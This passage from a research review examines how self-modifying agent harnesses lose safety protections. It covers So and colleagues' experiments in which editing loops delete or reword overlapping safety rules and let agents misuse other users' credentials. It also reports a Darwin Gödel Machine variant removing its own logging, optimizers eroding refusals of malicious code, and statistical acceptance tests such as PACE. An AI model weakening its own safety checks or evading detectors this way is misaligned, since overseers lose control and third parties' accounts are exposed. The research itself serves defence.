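The assistant works in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates by writing Python. A program recorded misuse whenever the assistant used another user's access for anything beyond logging in, or changed that user's account. So et al. measured misuse with all 16 combinations of the rules. The table shows seven of these combinations for the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a weaker one, Qwen3-30B.

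| Rules in the harness | Misuse with DeepSeek | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% | 13% |
| Match check only | 1% | 60% |
| Account check and warning | 6% | 33% |
| Warning only | 17% | 47% |
| Account check only | 42% | 40% |
| None | 69% | 60% |

With DeepSeek, either the owner label or the match check is enough on its own, so an edit can delete one without visible harm as long as the other remains. With Qwen3-30B, the match check alone is no better than having no rules.

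### Margin

So and colleagues count a harness as protected if misuse is at most 5%. Its margin is the smallest number of further rules whose loss would push misuse above that limit. If T is the current set of rules, T′ a smaller set that remains after some deletions, and h(T′) the misuse rate with those rules, then

m(T) = the smallest |T \ T′| for which h(T′) > 5%

where |T \ T′| is the number of deleted rules. With DeepSeek, no single deletion from the full set raises misuse above 5%. Deleting both the owner label and the match check leaves the account check and the warning, with misuse of 5.8%, so the margin is 2. That is barely above the limit, and part of it comes from the scoring program counting the account check itself as misuse. If it did not, the starting margin would be 3, but So and colleagues found that this would not change their conclusions.

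Testing the current harness can't reveal the margin, because the margin depends on what would happen if rules were missing. Harnesses with margins of 3 and 1 can both show no misuse.

### Why a small test rarely notices

In most of the experiments, an acceptance rule compared parent and child on a batch of 40 tasks, of which about four contained another user's password. After a masked deletion, the child misuses credentials in at most 5% of such tasks. The chance that four of them reveal any new misuse is therefore at most

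1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19

Earlier deletions, which left at least one effective protection in place, had a measured new-misuse rate of 1.6%, so a four-task test would reveal the misuse only about 6% of the time. Deletions that removed the last effective protection caused new misuse in 42% of tasks, which the same test would reveal 89% of the time.

### Loops that delete rules on purpose

So and colleagues ran 411 loops of self-modification under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safety rule in each round, usually for eight rounds, and the acceptance rule determined whether the deletion was kept. In the other 18, a language model was free to rewrite the harness. The results show which deletions the acceptance rules allow, but they are weak evidence of how often real agents propose them.

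The second environment, OpsSim, is a simulated operations service. The agent handles tickets for clearing old cache or lock entries, and following the advice in some tickets would also delete an entry still in use. Under the environment's four rules, the agent must stay within the ticket's scope, ask the owner before deleting, avoid administrator rights where possible, and do a trial run before any broad deletion.

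### Deletions accepted by chance

In AppWorld, deleting a safety rule made little difference to how many tasks DeepSeek solved. An acceptance test that kept any child with a higher score than its parent still accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Because scores were noisy, it also accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. Five of the six loops that used this test ended above the misuse limit, four of them with no safety rules left. The final harnesses solved no more new tasks than the starting one.

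A significance test accepted only 4% of the deletions, and none of the six loops that used it lost protection. The test counts the repairs and breakages in a batch and calculates how likely at least that many repairs would be if each changed outcome were equally likely to be a repair or a breakage. It accepts the edit only if that probability is below 5%. With no breakages, four repairs give a probability of 1/2⁴, or 6.3%, so the test rejects the edit, while five give 3.1%, which is low enough to accept it.

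The significance test provides this protection by rejecting nearly every edit. It accepted a beneficial edit, which raised success by 7.5 percentage points, only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the simple rule. Because each round brings another chance of a mistake, So and colleagues project that 19% of the harnesses under the significance test would have lost protection after 64 rounds.

### Deletions accepted for a real gain

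The significance test stops deletions that help only by luck. If a safety rule makes the agent slower or more likely to run out of steps, deleting it really does raise the score, and the test lets it go. So and colleagues describe both situations with one quantity:

z = g × √n / σ

Here g is the edit's average gain per task, n is the number of tasks in the batch, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between child and parent on a single task, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The simple rule accepts the edit with probability about Φ(z), and the significance test accepts it with probability about Φ(z − 1.645).

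An edit with no effect has z = 0, so the formula gives acceptance rates of 50% for the simple rule and 5% for the significance test. The true rate for the simple rule is lower because it rejects ties. Suppose deleting a safety rule gains 10 points and σ is 0.4. With 40 tasks, z is 1.58, and the simple rule accepts the deletion 94% of the time, compared with 47% for the significance test. With 160 tasks, z doubles and the significance test's acceptance rate rises to 94%.

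OpsSim contained such a case. When So and colleagues limited the agent to three steps per ticket, DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary tickets with all four rules and 100% with none. For DeepSeek and two GPT models, asking the owner was the only rule that was enough on its own. Yet when a loop proposed deleting that rule from the full set, the deletion passed the significance test in 15 of 20 cases. The test measured the gain correctly but did not account for the rule's purpose.

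### Larger batches and cheaper deletions

Next, So and colleagues controlled how often the rules kept the agent from finishing a ticket. They gave the agent four steps, enough to follow the rules and still finish when the owner answered, and had the owner fail to answer on a chosen share of tickets. The agent couldn't finish those tickets while it was required to ask the owner. The table shows how many of six loops lost protection under the significance test.

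| Share of tickets that asking the owner cost | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not run | 0 | Not run |
| 3% | Not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8% | Not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | Not run |
| 32% | Not run | 4 | Not run |

When the rule caused 15% of tasks to fail, all six harnesses stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks, and all six lost protection with batches of 40. This is mostly because a change must repair at least five tasks to be accepted. Deleting the rule repairs about three tasks in a batch of 20 and six in a batch of 40. The chance of repairing at least five is roughly 17% for the smaller batch and 74% for the larger one.

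More test tasks normally make an acceptance decision more reliable, and they did here too, because the larger batch measured the gain more accurately. But the score left out nearly all of the rule's value, so measuring the score more accurately made losing the rule more likely. It is less certain exactly how much the rule had to lower the score before it was deleted in the 120-task batches, because those batches repeated some tasks. If each task counted only once, four of the ten accepted deletions would have failed the test.

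### Rewritten checks

When a language model could edit freely, it weakened the checks inside rules and rarely deleted a whole rule. One version required the account check only if the assistant had used a note whose owner was uncertain. With a confusing note, the assistant may wrongly conclude that the password belongs to the requester and skip the check. As the only rule in the harness, this version allowed misuse in 63% of tests, compared with 38% for the original wording.

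The free-form loops that could change safety text accepted ten edits to it, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points. Here the agent seems to have become slightly better at its tasks by checking less, whereas the AppWorld gains from the planted deletions were mostly luck.

So and colleagues also ran GEPA, the prompt optimizer from the eight-edit experiments, and found a similar loss. Comparing the safety text before and after would not have revealed it, because the final harnesses kept every safety rule word for word. In two of three GEPA runs, the optimizer rewrote the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still followed the unchanged rules and did not misuse the credentials. Qwen3-30B misused them in two of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and five of 40 with the other, compared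 with none of 80 with the original.

### Changing the model

Losing a safety margin does no harm until something else fails. To test one such failure, So and colleagues gave the final harnesses to a different model, as an operator might do to save money or after a provider retires a model.

One AppWorld loop accepted a change only if it raised the score and caused no new misuse in the batch. The loop accepted the deletion of the account check, then the owner label, then the warning, and then rejected five attempts to delete the match check. Misuse with DeepSeek rose only from 0% to 2.5%, and the margin fell from 2 to 1. With Qwen3-30B, the same final harness led to misuse in 57.5% of runs.

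Two rules that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another. DeepSeek could do without the owner label, but Qwen3-30B depended on it. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in two of 200 runs with harnesses that kept the label and at least one other rule, in nine of 40 with harnesses that kept only the label, and in 89 of 200 with harnesses that lacked the label.

The size of the effect depends on using a weak model. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few people would choose it for this job. With two stronger models, misuse under the final harness from that loop was at most 5%. Strong models also avoid some harms without being told to. In a simulated shop, DeepSeek still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customers' orders and accounts after So and colleagues deleted the instruction to ask. A model's default behavior can therefore also hide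 the loss of a rule from tests until a model that behaves differently replaces it.

### Testing for harm and testing for margin

One possible remedy is to test each child on more tasks that could cause harm. The table compares five acceptance rules in AppWorld, with six loops per rule. The first four accept a child only if it scores higher than its parent.

| Acceptance rule | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
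|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score only | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| No new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| No new misuse in 120 extra runs, and at most 5% in total | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| At most 5% misuse with any one rule removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The 120 extra runs prevented every loss of protection under DeepSeek, but five of the six final harnesses had a margin of only 1. When So and colleagues built a version of OpsSim with exactly one rule against each danger, the same test rejected every harmful deletion and kept all the rules. The test failed to protect the margin only where rules overlapped.

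The fourth acceptance rule tests the margin more directly by removing each safety rule from the child in turn and measuring misuse with the others in place. Engineers test backup systems the same way, switching off one part to see whether the others still work. This method kept more safety rules than the 120 extra runs did, for a similar amount of computation. In the three-step version of OpsSim, it kept every loop protected, but the safety rules it preserved lowered success on ordinary tickets by 35 points compared with the simple acceptance rule. Because it tests only whole rules, it didn't stop a model from weakening the match check by rewording it.

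Another remedy is to restore the parent's safety text before testing each child, so that the agent can't edit it. In four free-form loops, this method averaged a 73% success rate, the highest of any method, with no misuse under DeepSeek and 1.9% under Qwen3-30B. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule to ask the owner kept all six loops protected but lowered performance by 5 points. However, someone has to know which text to freeze, and one of the final harnesses gained a tip, outside the frozen part, that discouraged "extra profile/account checks".

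### Predictions that failed

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part, and six could not be scored. Half of the 14 tests behind their main claims failed as stated. Most of these failures concerned the size of an effect. For example, the number of loops lost under the significance test fell from six to four at the highest cost, when it had been predicted to keep rising.

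An acceptance rule that rejected changes causing new misuse in the batch was predicted to protect every loop when each danger had only one safety rule against it, but five of six loops lost protection. Each safety rule prevented only one kind of accident, and the four or so risky tasks in a batch often didn't include that kind. Small tests can therefore miss the loss of a safety rule even when no overlapping rule hides it.

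So and colleagues first expected real gains to drive the deletions in AppWorld, but changed their explanation to chance acceptance when that result did not repeat on new tasks. Their later experiments support the new explanation, but both environments have only four rules and one type of harm.

### Checks that are present but don't work

A safety check in a harness can also lose its effect while its text looks intact. *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026), a workshop paper cited by So and colleagues, addresses this with a "semantic floor", which requires an edited check to still behave like a reference version. So and colleagues added a similar floor to their own simulation, requiring each child to stay below the misuse limit. No harness lost protection, but the margin fell to 1, so a check on current behaviour still allows masked deletions.

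A check fails most simply when it has nothing to examine. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a bookkeeping agent whose work passed if debits equalled credits and every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions. In another example, a program that looked for invented legal citations built its search pattern from the same file it used to verify them. It missed citations to any series of court reports not in that file, so a document containing one passed. The variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its own logging defeated a detector in much the same way.

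Wang and Qi propose testing a check by taking a real input, removing the property the check is supposed to judge, and running the check the same number of times on both versions. If the scores are the same, the check is ignoring that property. Their test took 40 calls to a language model. They advise repeating the test after any change of model, prompt or request format, because a check that worked in one set-up failed in another. They also found that a company gateway dropped a required output format from their requests without reporting an error.

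### Safety lost without deleting a rule

Much of an agent's safe behaviour comes from its model's training, and changes to the harness can also weaken that behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such unintended harmful change misevolution. In one test, an agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted software-repair tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Adding these strategies to its prompt reduced its refusal rate for malicious code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that led to harmful code rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

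A second test is closer to harness editing. The optimizer AFlow rewrote the control logic around Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds to improve its score on short programming exercises, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final version generated three answers and favoured the most detailed one when choosing among them. This procedure can be unsafe even though it doesn't look it, because the most detailed answer to a request for malicious code is often the most harmful. For example, it preferred a program that really contacted an attacker's server to one that only printed a message.

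Freezing the safety text would not have helped here, because the optimiser didn't need to remove any of it. An instruction to pay attention to safety when choosing an answer raised refusals only to 13.1%. Shao and colleagues had more success with the first agent when they told it to treat its stored strategies as references and make its own decision. Its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. Each result compares one system before and after it changed, so the figures may not generalise to other agents, but neither optimisation process measured refusals.

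The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but much less safe by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds led to high ratings.

### Unsafe versions that stay in use

An agent may keep using a faulty version of its code even after the failure is detected. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models edit small permission-checking programs to use fewer resources. A typical starting program checked a user's permission before every action. An edited version saved the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed, which used fewer resources and still passed every test.

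The researchers then introduced delegated permission, where one person's access depends on a grant from someone else. If that grant ended, the token stayed the same, so the edited program continued to act without permission. The original program remained correct because it checked permission every time. As with a masked deletion, the extra checks had looked unnecessary only under the tested conditions.

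An archive still contains safe versions in this situation, but each version's score came from the old tests. In 22 of 48 histories, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing by these old scores kept the same unsafe program in use through 100 edits, although a correct alternative was in the archive every time. When they reran the new tests on the archived programs and updated the scores, those tests detected no unsafe programs still in use, but a separate set of tests detected three unsafe programs in the 48 histories. In a related experiment, retesting only the programs chosen for editing did not change the number of unsafe programs in use, so the update has to cover the program in use.

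When acceptance rules reject a new version, they usually keep the current one, which is safe only if the current version is itself safe. Zhang and colleagues gave two editors 42 programs that had already failed, with two attempts to repair each. In 14 cases, every attempt failed the tests. Keeping the current version left an unsafe program running in all 14, whereas returning to the original program restored safety. Returning to the original works only while it is still correct. After a separate change made every archived program unsafe, the only protection was to pause the agent until an edit passed the new tests.

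## HyperAgents: editing the editing procedure and forecasting bad edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own code, but not the step in which o1 proposed what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Hyperagents*. Their system, HyperAgents, combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. An edit can therefore improve or damage how the meta agent makes later edits.

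The improver in STOP, a forerunner of HyperAgents, also rewrote itself, but it always continued from the latest version. HyperAgents keeps an archive and samples parents from it, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

In the starting program, the task agent makes one call to a language model. The meta agent has a shell, a file editor, access to earlier versions and their results, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can't change the lottery or the evaluation.

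### What an editable meta agent added

Letting agents edit their own editing procedure made little difference in coding. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at their tasks, which is plausible only when the tasks involve coding.

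Zhang and colleagues therefore added two other tasks. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's movements while the robot learns. The table shows median results on held-out tasks.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents | 71.0% | 0.372 |
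| HyperAgents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| HyperAgents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. It also did better than a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task, but that difference was not significant.

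The zero scores for paper decisions exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored 0% because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and a coin toss would get half of them right. Fixing the format could therefore account for most of the 71 points, and better judgement for the rest. The fixed meta agent still failed to make this simple repair in most runs, even with 100 attempts.

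### Moving the meta agent to a new task

To test whether the improved editing procedure helped on a new task, Zhang and colleagues took agents from the paper and robot runs and had them grade solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The meta agent had 50 attempts to improve the task agent and could not change itself during this test. The researchers also transferred each half of the program separately.

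| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

This is good evidence that edits to a meta agent can carry over to a new kind of task, because nearly all of the benefit came with the meta agent. But the initial task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so the test mainly measures whether a meta agent can find and fix such a fault. The gain was much smaller when the researchers paired a transferred meta agent with a good human-designed grader. After 200 attempts, accuracy on the full set of grading problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

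The evidence for compounding is weaker still. In one comparison, the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 attempts. Runs that began with transferred agents had a head start, but they ended at 64.0%, compared with 61.0% for runs that began from scratch, and the difference was not significant.

### Damage that the task score misses

Some meta agents wrote code to track scores across generations and kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one run, generation 64 judged 61% of papers correctly and accepted 53% of them. By generation 66, accuracy had fallen to 52% and the acceptance rate had risen to 94%. In its notes, the meta agent attributed the fall in accuracy to an over-correction in generation 65, and its next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. It aimed for 62% to 64% accuracy, about the same as the 63% generation 55 had already reached. The notes helped the agent notice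 the problem, but a mistaken diagnosis in them could also carry over to later versions, as a faulty skill does.

In that example the damage was in the task agent, so it showed up in the score. A broken meta agent is harder to detect because the score measures only the task agent. A version could solve many tasks and still be unable to make a useful edit.

The lottery could favour such a version, because it lowers a parent's weight for each working child. Suppose two versions have the same score, but one has four working children and the other has none because its meta agent is too damaged to produce any. The sound version's weight is a fifth of the damaged version's, so the system would keep wasting attempts on the damaged one. This follows from the formula, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

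### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, propose a way to detect poor editors. Their system judges a version by how well its whole family performs, meaning the version itself and all its descendants. For each version, it adds up the passed and failed tests in that family:

family score = passes / (passes + failures)

Suppose the archive contains this family tree, in which every version has attempted 20 tasks:

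```
Start: 8 of 20
├── A: 12 of 20
│   ├── A1: 8 of 20
│   └── A2: 7 of 20
└── B: 9 of 20
    └── B1: 12 of 20
        └── B2: 14 of 20
```

| Version | Own score | Family's passes | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 12 + 8 + 7 = 27 of 60 | 45% |
| B | 45% | 9 + 12 + 14 = 35 of 60 | 58% |
| B1 | 60% | 12 + 14 = 26 of 40 | 65% |
| B2 | 70% | 14 of 20 | 70% |

A and B1 have the same individual score, but A's children did worse than A, while B1's child did better than B1. B now ranks above A, even though its individual score is the lowest of the four.

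For each version, the system draws a random number from a range centred near the version's family score, and the version with the highest draw makes the next edit. The range is wider when the family has few test results, so a new version still has a chance of being chosen.

Wang and colleagues' system also allocates tests differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests every new child on a fixed batch of tasks. It runs one task at a time and favours versions that have done well so far. It adds a new version only when the total number of tests, raised to the power of 0.6, is at least the number of versions in the archive. With 10 versions in the archive, it must have run at least 47 tests before adding another. A child that performs poorly therefore gets few tests before the system moves on to others.

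### How well a version's own score predicts its descendants

Wang and colleagues used finished runs to test how well each selection measure predicted the best score among a version's descendants. The measures used by SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine correlated with that score at only 0.27 to 0.44, while the family score correlated at 0.78 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated the family score without the branch that contained the best descendant.

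These correlations give more weight to versions with more test results. Without the weighting, the family score's lead on the SWE-bench tasks shrinks, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA's measure. Larger families also have more chances to include a lucky high score, which could inflate the correlations. The results still support the narrower claim that a version's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform.

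The three systems then started from the same agent, with a budget of 800 task attempts each.

| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot | Processor hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks, so the saving in processor time is the clearer result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the family score, because the systems distribute their tests differently.

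SICA's editing procedure stopped working during its SWE-bench run. After 360 task attempts, its requests repeatedly exceeded the language model's input limit, and it made no further edits. Its best agent still solved half the tasks. Wang and colleagues don't establish whether one of SICA's own edits caused the problem.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the run had not used, the score rose less, from 34.8% to 40.1%. Liu and colleagues later reused the family score in their Mendel Gödel Machine.

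A family score depends on descendants, so the system must make several edits before it can identify a poor editor. The family score also uses the same benchmark as a version's own score, so it can't reveal damage that the benchmark misses.

### Forecasting an edit before testing it

Another approach is to predict what an edit will do before paying for the test. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecaster to HyperAgents. It is a program that asks a language model how a proposed edit would affect each task. One round works as follows:

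1. The meta agent drafts an edit.
2. The forecaster reads the draft, the parent's results and the records of earlier edits. For each coding task, it gives the probability that the child will solve the task, submit a patch that fails, submit no patch, or not finish.
3. The system averages the probabilities of success and subtracts the forecaster's average overestimate on past edits.
4. If the result is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once.
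5. The child attempts the tasks whatever the forecast was, and then joins the archive.

Suppose the parent solved five of the ten comparison tasks, and the forecaster predicts that the child will solve 54%. If its past forecasts were 8 percentage points too high on average, the corrected forecast is 46%, which is below the parent's 50% and prompts a revision.

### A misplaced quotation mark

In one coding run, the meta agent edited a prompt stored in a Python file and left some of the text outside the quotation marks. The mistake would have looked something like this:

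```python
PROMPT = """
Read the code before you edit it.
"""
Run the tests after every edit.
```

Python treats the last line as code and can't run the file, so the child would have failed every task. The forecaster gave each task an 88% chance of not finishing, which triggered a revision. The meta agent then checked the syntax and moved the quotation marks, and the repaired version solved 11 tasks.

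The forecast added little to the information the meta agent already had. The agent had detected the damage while drafting but reached its tool-call limit before finishing the repair. The revision gave it another chance to do so. An ordinary syntax check would also have detected the error, with almost no overhead.

In a second case, the forecast may have contributed more. The meta agent had written a fix for one formatting fault in the text of research papers, and the forecaster predicted that the fix would not affect most papers. During the revision, the meta agent looked at saved papers, found leftover template text, and extended its edit to remove that too.

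### Forecasts or second drafts?

Xie and colleagues tested the best agent from each run on 166 held-out Polyglot tasks. The starting agent solved 16.3% of them. Over five runs of 40 generations, the median was 21.7% (36 tasks) for HyperAgents and 29.5% (49 tasks) for HyperAgents with forecasts.

The runs with forecasts also used about 3.4 times as many tokens. With an equal token budget, their lead in the best score so far, averaged over the run, fell from 46% to 10.9%. That comparison used the tasks that guided the edits, so it is unclear how much of the lead on held-out tasks would remain with an equal token budget.

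Some of the benefit must come from writing a second draft. To separate this from the effect of the forecast, Xie and colleagues ran versions that revised every draft, with and without a forecast, and one whose forecaster never changed. The table shows the average share of ten preliminary tasks that the children solved, including children that solved none. The first two columns of figures are medians over five runs.

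| Method | Tasks solved by an average child | Children that solved at least four of ten | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision (HyperAgents) | 17.0% | 5.0% | 49 million |
| Always revise, no forecast | 29.3% | 35.0% | 139 million |
| Always revise, with forecast | 36.5% | 57.5% | 208 million |
| Revise after a predicted decline, fixed forecaster | 28.3% | 30.0% | 135 million |
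| Revise after a predicted decline, editable forecaster | 29.5% | 45.0% | 170 million |

By the first measure, asking the meta agent to reconsider every draft without a forecast did as well as the full method. Forecasts seem to help when every draft is revised, since the average child solved 36.5% of tasks with them and 29.3% without. But for the best score so far, the 95% intervals for the full method's lead over each of the other three revising methods include zero. The experiment supports revising drafts more strongly than it supports forecasting.

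### How accurate was the forecaster?

Xie and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving each of the four coding outcomes a 25% chance scores 0.75. In one set of coding edits, an update to the forecaster lowered its loss from 0.617 to 0.595. Both scores are better than an even guess, but the updated forecaster was still far from reliable.

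The forecaster tended to improve. New versions beat the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons on later edits. If each comparison were a coin flip, 19 or more wins would happen about 4% of the time, but comparisons from the same run are not fully independent. On fixed sets of old edits from selected runs, the final forecasters had 8.7% to 24.4% lower loss than the first ones. In a separate test on 15 edits, hiding the proposed change made the forecasts worse, so the forecaster was using the edit and not just the parent's record.

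A forecaster already trained on paper decisions and robot rewards also helped on a new task, maths grading. Runs that started with it had a median held-out accuracy 4 points higher than runs with a new forecaster and 8 points higher than runs with HyperAgents alone.

These measures don't show how often a predicted decline was correct. The meta agent replaces the draft before anyone tests it, so false alarms go undetected. To find out, the researchers could test a random sample of drafts as well as their revisions.

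### Is an editable forecaster an independent check?

The meta agent can rewrite the forecaster's code and instructions, so an edit could in principle make its forecasts too optimistic. Xie and colleagues therefore test each new version of the forecaster. The meta agent may propose one every five generations, and the proposed version then has to forecast the next five edits. It replaces the current version only if its loss is lower and it predicts the overall score at least as accurately. The agent can't change the outcomes, the loss or this rule.

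In the coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the edits and the forecasts, so it could easily miss the same mistake twice. Forecasts from a different model would be more independent, but that model would still be judging the code without running it.

A poor forecast does limited harm because the child is still tested afterwards. If the forecaster misses a decline, it can still show up in the child's score, as it would have without a forecast. A false alarm leads to an extra revision, which may replace a good draft. That could matter for edits that lower the score at first but lead to better versions later, like the two in the ancestry of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. The rule applies to exactly these edits, although the meta agent can keep its draft.

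All branches of the archive share one forecaster, so a fault in it can affect all later edits, whereas a damaged meta agent affects only its own descendants. The forecaster also predicts only task results. If an edit deleted one of two overlapping safety rules, an accurate forecast would show no decline, so the meta agent would not be asked to reconsider the edit.

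## Acceptance rules with statistical guarantees

Only a test of the modified agent can show whether an edit helped, though a forecast of the edit's effect can prompt a second draft. Even an external test is noisy when it covers only a few dozen tasks. Keeping an edit is justified only if the measured improvement is larger than chance would produce, given how many other edits the agent has tried, and also holds on tasks outside the test.

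### False improvements from repeated tests

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task and creates 20 children, each with a single edit that has no effect. On a test of 40 tasks, each child's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best child will appear to solve about 65% of the tasks.

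A rule that accepts any rise in score will keep many useless edits. So and colleagues measured a 36% acceptance rate for edits that changed nothing. At that rate, an agent that tries 20 useless edits will accept about seven. A significance test with a 5% false-positive rate reduces this to one on average, but the chance of accepting at least one is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The standard correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the limit falls from 5% to 0.25%, and an edit that breaks no tasks must repair nine instead of five to pass. The correction makes real improvements harder to accept and requires knowing in advance how many edits the agent will try. Adding tasks to each test helps slowly, since halving the noise takes four times as many tasks.

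### PACE: a test that can stop at any time

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of tasks is fixed in advance. If a developer checks the result after every task and stops as soon as the test passes, the error rate rises well above 5%, because each check is another opportunity to pass by chance. *PACE* instead uses a test based on betting, whose error guarantee remains valid no matter when the developer stops.

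The parent and child attempt the same tasks one by one, and the rule ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the child for each remaining task. A repair, where only the child solves the task, multiplies the stake by 1.5. A breakage, where only the parent solves it, multiplies the stake by 0.5. If repairs and breakages are equally likely, the stake stays at 1 on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The rule accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

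| Breakages so far | Repairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |

A typical edit from the Darwin Gödel Machine, with seven repairs and six breakages, would leave a stake of 0.27.

In the experiments, a language model proposed prompt edits for small Qwen2.5 models that solved school maths problems. The acceptance rules reused the same 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted edit had really helped. In one set-up, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so a large improvement was possible. In the other, no large improvement was possible, and the models' answers varied randomly between runs.

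| Set-up and model size | Edits kept per run, any rise | Share of these that were false | Edits kept per run, PACE | Accuracy change, any rise | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Harmful instruction, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 points | +74 points |
| No large gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 points | 0 points |
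| No large gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 points | −1 point |
| No large gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 points | 0 points |

The simple rule kept many useless edits, but these clearly harmed only the smallest model. PACE's 20-point lead with the 3B model could be due to chance, since there were only five runs and the simple rule's results varied widely. In the first set-up, an ordinary paired test on a fixed number of tasks matched PACE. Most of the benefit there came from using a significance test at all, and the option to stop early mainly reduced computation, by about 18% compared with the simple rule.

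PACE's caution can make it miss real improvements. Eight repairs without a breakage on 40 tasks is an apparent gain of 20 points, so a test that small can't confirm a modest improvement. When the planted instruction was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, runs with PACE gained 14 points on average and runs with the simple rule gained 18. So and colleagues found that raising a significance test's error rate from 5% to 20% increased its acceptance of a real 7.5-point improvement from 8% to 54%, but the looser test also accepted 17% of masked deletions of safety rules.

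The guarantee also covers each edit separately, so 20 useless edits can still produce one false acceptance on average. If the editor has seen the results on the 40 tasks, it can write an edit that helps only with those tasks. The stake would grow, and the rule would accept the edit. *PACE* offers experimental evidence, but no proof, that reusing tasks did little harm.

### Gains on failed tasks and changes on solved ones

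PACE tests whether repairs outnumber breakages. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the gain on failed tasks must be to outweigh any losses on solved ones.

Let Z be the parent's failure rate. Because an agent's answers vary between runs, a task that the parent fails 30% of the time counts as 0.3 of a failed task and 0.7 of a solved one. The change in the average score is then

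change = L + (1 − Z)·R

Let Z be the fraction of failed tasks, and let L be their contribution to the total change, which equals Z times their average gain. Let R be the average change on solved tasks, so the total change is L + (1 − Z)·R. If D is the average absolute change on solved tasks, then R is at least −D, and the total change is at least L − (1 − Z)·D.

If L is at least λ and D is at most δ, the edit must improve the agent when

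λ > (1 − Z)δ

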